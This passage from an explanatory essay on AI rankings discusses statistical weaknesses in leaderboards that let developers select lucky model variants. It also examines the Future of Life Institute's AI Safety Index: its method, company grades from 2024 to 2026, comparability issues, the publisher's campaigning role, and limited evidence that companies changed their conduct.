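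The correlation has to be calculated on the same score that determines the rank. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 when all the questions were pooled but 0.46 for the average of two test scores. The smaller test had 8.6% of the questions but produced about 91% of the random variation in that average. Safety indexes that average several tests could have the same weakness. A developer looking for a lucky variant would gain most from luck on the shortest test, so the publisher should make that test longer or give it less weight.

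The method cannot show that a developer tested any hidden variants. It also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any results. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover a company that tests a model, studies the failures, trains a new version and tests again, which is probably how many developers work. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers to state how many variants they had and to provide a record of how they fixed the set beforehand. They warn that a declared number alone proves little.

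### The AI Safety Index

Arena shows that a ranking can change how developers test and choose their models. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has graded many of the same companies four times since 2024, can help show whether a safety ranking changes their wider conduct.

The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published plan for managing dangerous abilities, and existential safety concerns its plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute chose which companies to grade on safety partly by their position on Arena, a ranking of ability.

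Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and safety benchmarks. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, and Robert Trager of the University of Oxford, then graded the companies. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades. It keeps individual grades confidential.

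The table shows the grades from all four editions. The 2024 grades come from an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which gives exact grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
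| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | — | — | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | — | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | — | — | — | F (0.33) |

Six of the seven companies graded in both summers improved their scores, by 0.02 to 0.26. xAI's score fell by 0.58, so the average gain across all seven was only 0.07.

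#### Why the editions are hard to compare

DeepSeek's grade went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year. Its conduct may have improved and then worsened, but the index also changed. In summer 2026 the institute added one indicator on serious incidents and another on military use, so a company could now lose marks for military work it had been doing for years. The military indicator also seems to have affected companies unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, but the institute says reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic.

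The reviewers changed too, since Trager was new to the panel. If one of seven reviewers grading an area is a full letter grade stricter than the rest, the average falls by 0.14. With only three reviewers, it falls by 0.33, which is more than any company gained between the two summers. A strict newcomer would probably lower every company's grade, so this affects trends between editions more than the ranking within one. The institute could measure the effect by asking new reviewers to also grade some of the previous edition's evidence.

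Changes in disclosure can look like changes in conduct. The institute relies mainly on what companies publish, and acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began, so reviewers had less information when they gave it an F. They also had other reasons for a low grade, including reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children.

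Reviewers now receive an explanation of Chinese regulation along with the evidence on Chinese companies. This should make the grading fairer, but it means a company's grade partly reflects the law it works under. The institute says this is the case for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a safety framework.

#### A campaigner as publisher

The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation. It published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The index's indicators include endorsement of that statement, participation in the institute's survey, and how companies try to influence AI safety laws.

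A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the publisher's politics. The possible effect is small but can matter near a boundary. If a reviewer gave equal weight to the ten indicators on information sharing, moving from no credit to an A on one of them would add 0.4 to that area's grade and about 0.07 to the overall score. OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+. (The institute's own text calls it a C+ in one place, although the table gives a C.)

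The institute selected the panel for expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. But its staff choose the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, and at least one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. All of this is public, and a company's lobbying against safety laws is arguably relevant to its safety. The institute could reassure sceptics by publishing a second set of grades without the indicators that depend on its own campaigns and survey. According to the 2024 forum post, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose of the index was "not to shame anybody". But public grades inevitably shame some companies, and any effect the index has on them probably depends on that.

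#### Did the companies change?

The index's clearest effect is to get some companies to disclose more. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey, which included questions about their financial ties to outside testers. The other four of the nine companies did not reply. The institute counts Meta and Google DeepMind as having shared details about whistleblower protections through the survey or related public documents.

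It is less clear that the index changed anything else. Five companies have published and updated safety frameworks, but the institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, which may also explain the frameworks. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI dropped below it. Reviewers credited Meta with a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but found that it enforced a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other ways. Writing a good policy is much easier than following it, so when an index gives marks for policies, companies have an incentive to write them without following them.

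Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned their most consequential promises, which were to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some of them now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still came first, with a score 0.02 higher than a year earlier. The threat of a lower grade evidently did not outweigh the companies' fear of falling behind in AI development.

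The grades cannot show what these companies would have done without the index. No study seems to have compared ranked developers with similar unranked ones, and almost every important developer now appears in some ranking. A publisher of a behaviour leaderboard could get better evidence by testing models on 20 kinds of harm, publishing scores for ten chosen at random, and keeping the other ten secret for a year. Equal improvement on both halves would probably mean that developers were making models safer in general, while improvement on only the published half would mean that they were working on the score. The publisher would have to tell developers privately about any serious weakness it found in the secret half, which would make the comparison less clear, but it would still learn more than it can from another year of rising scores.
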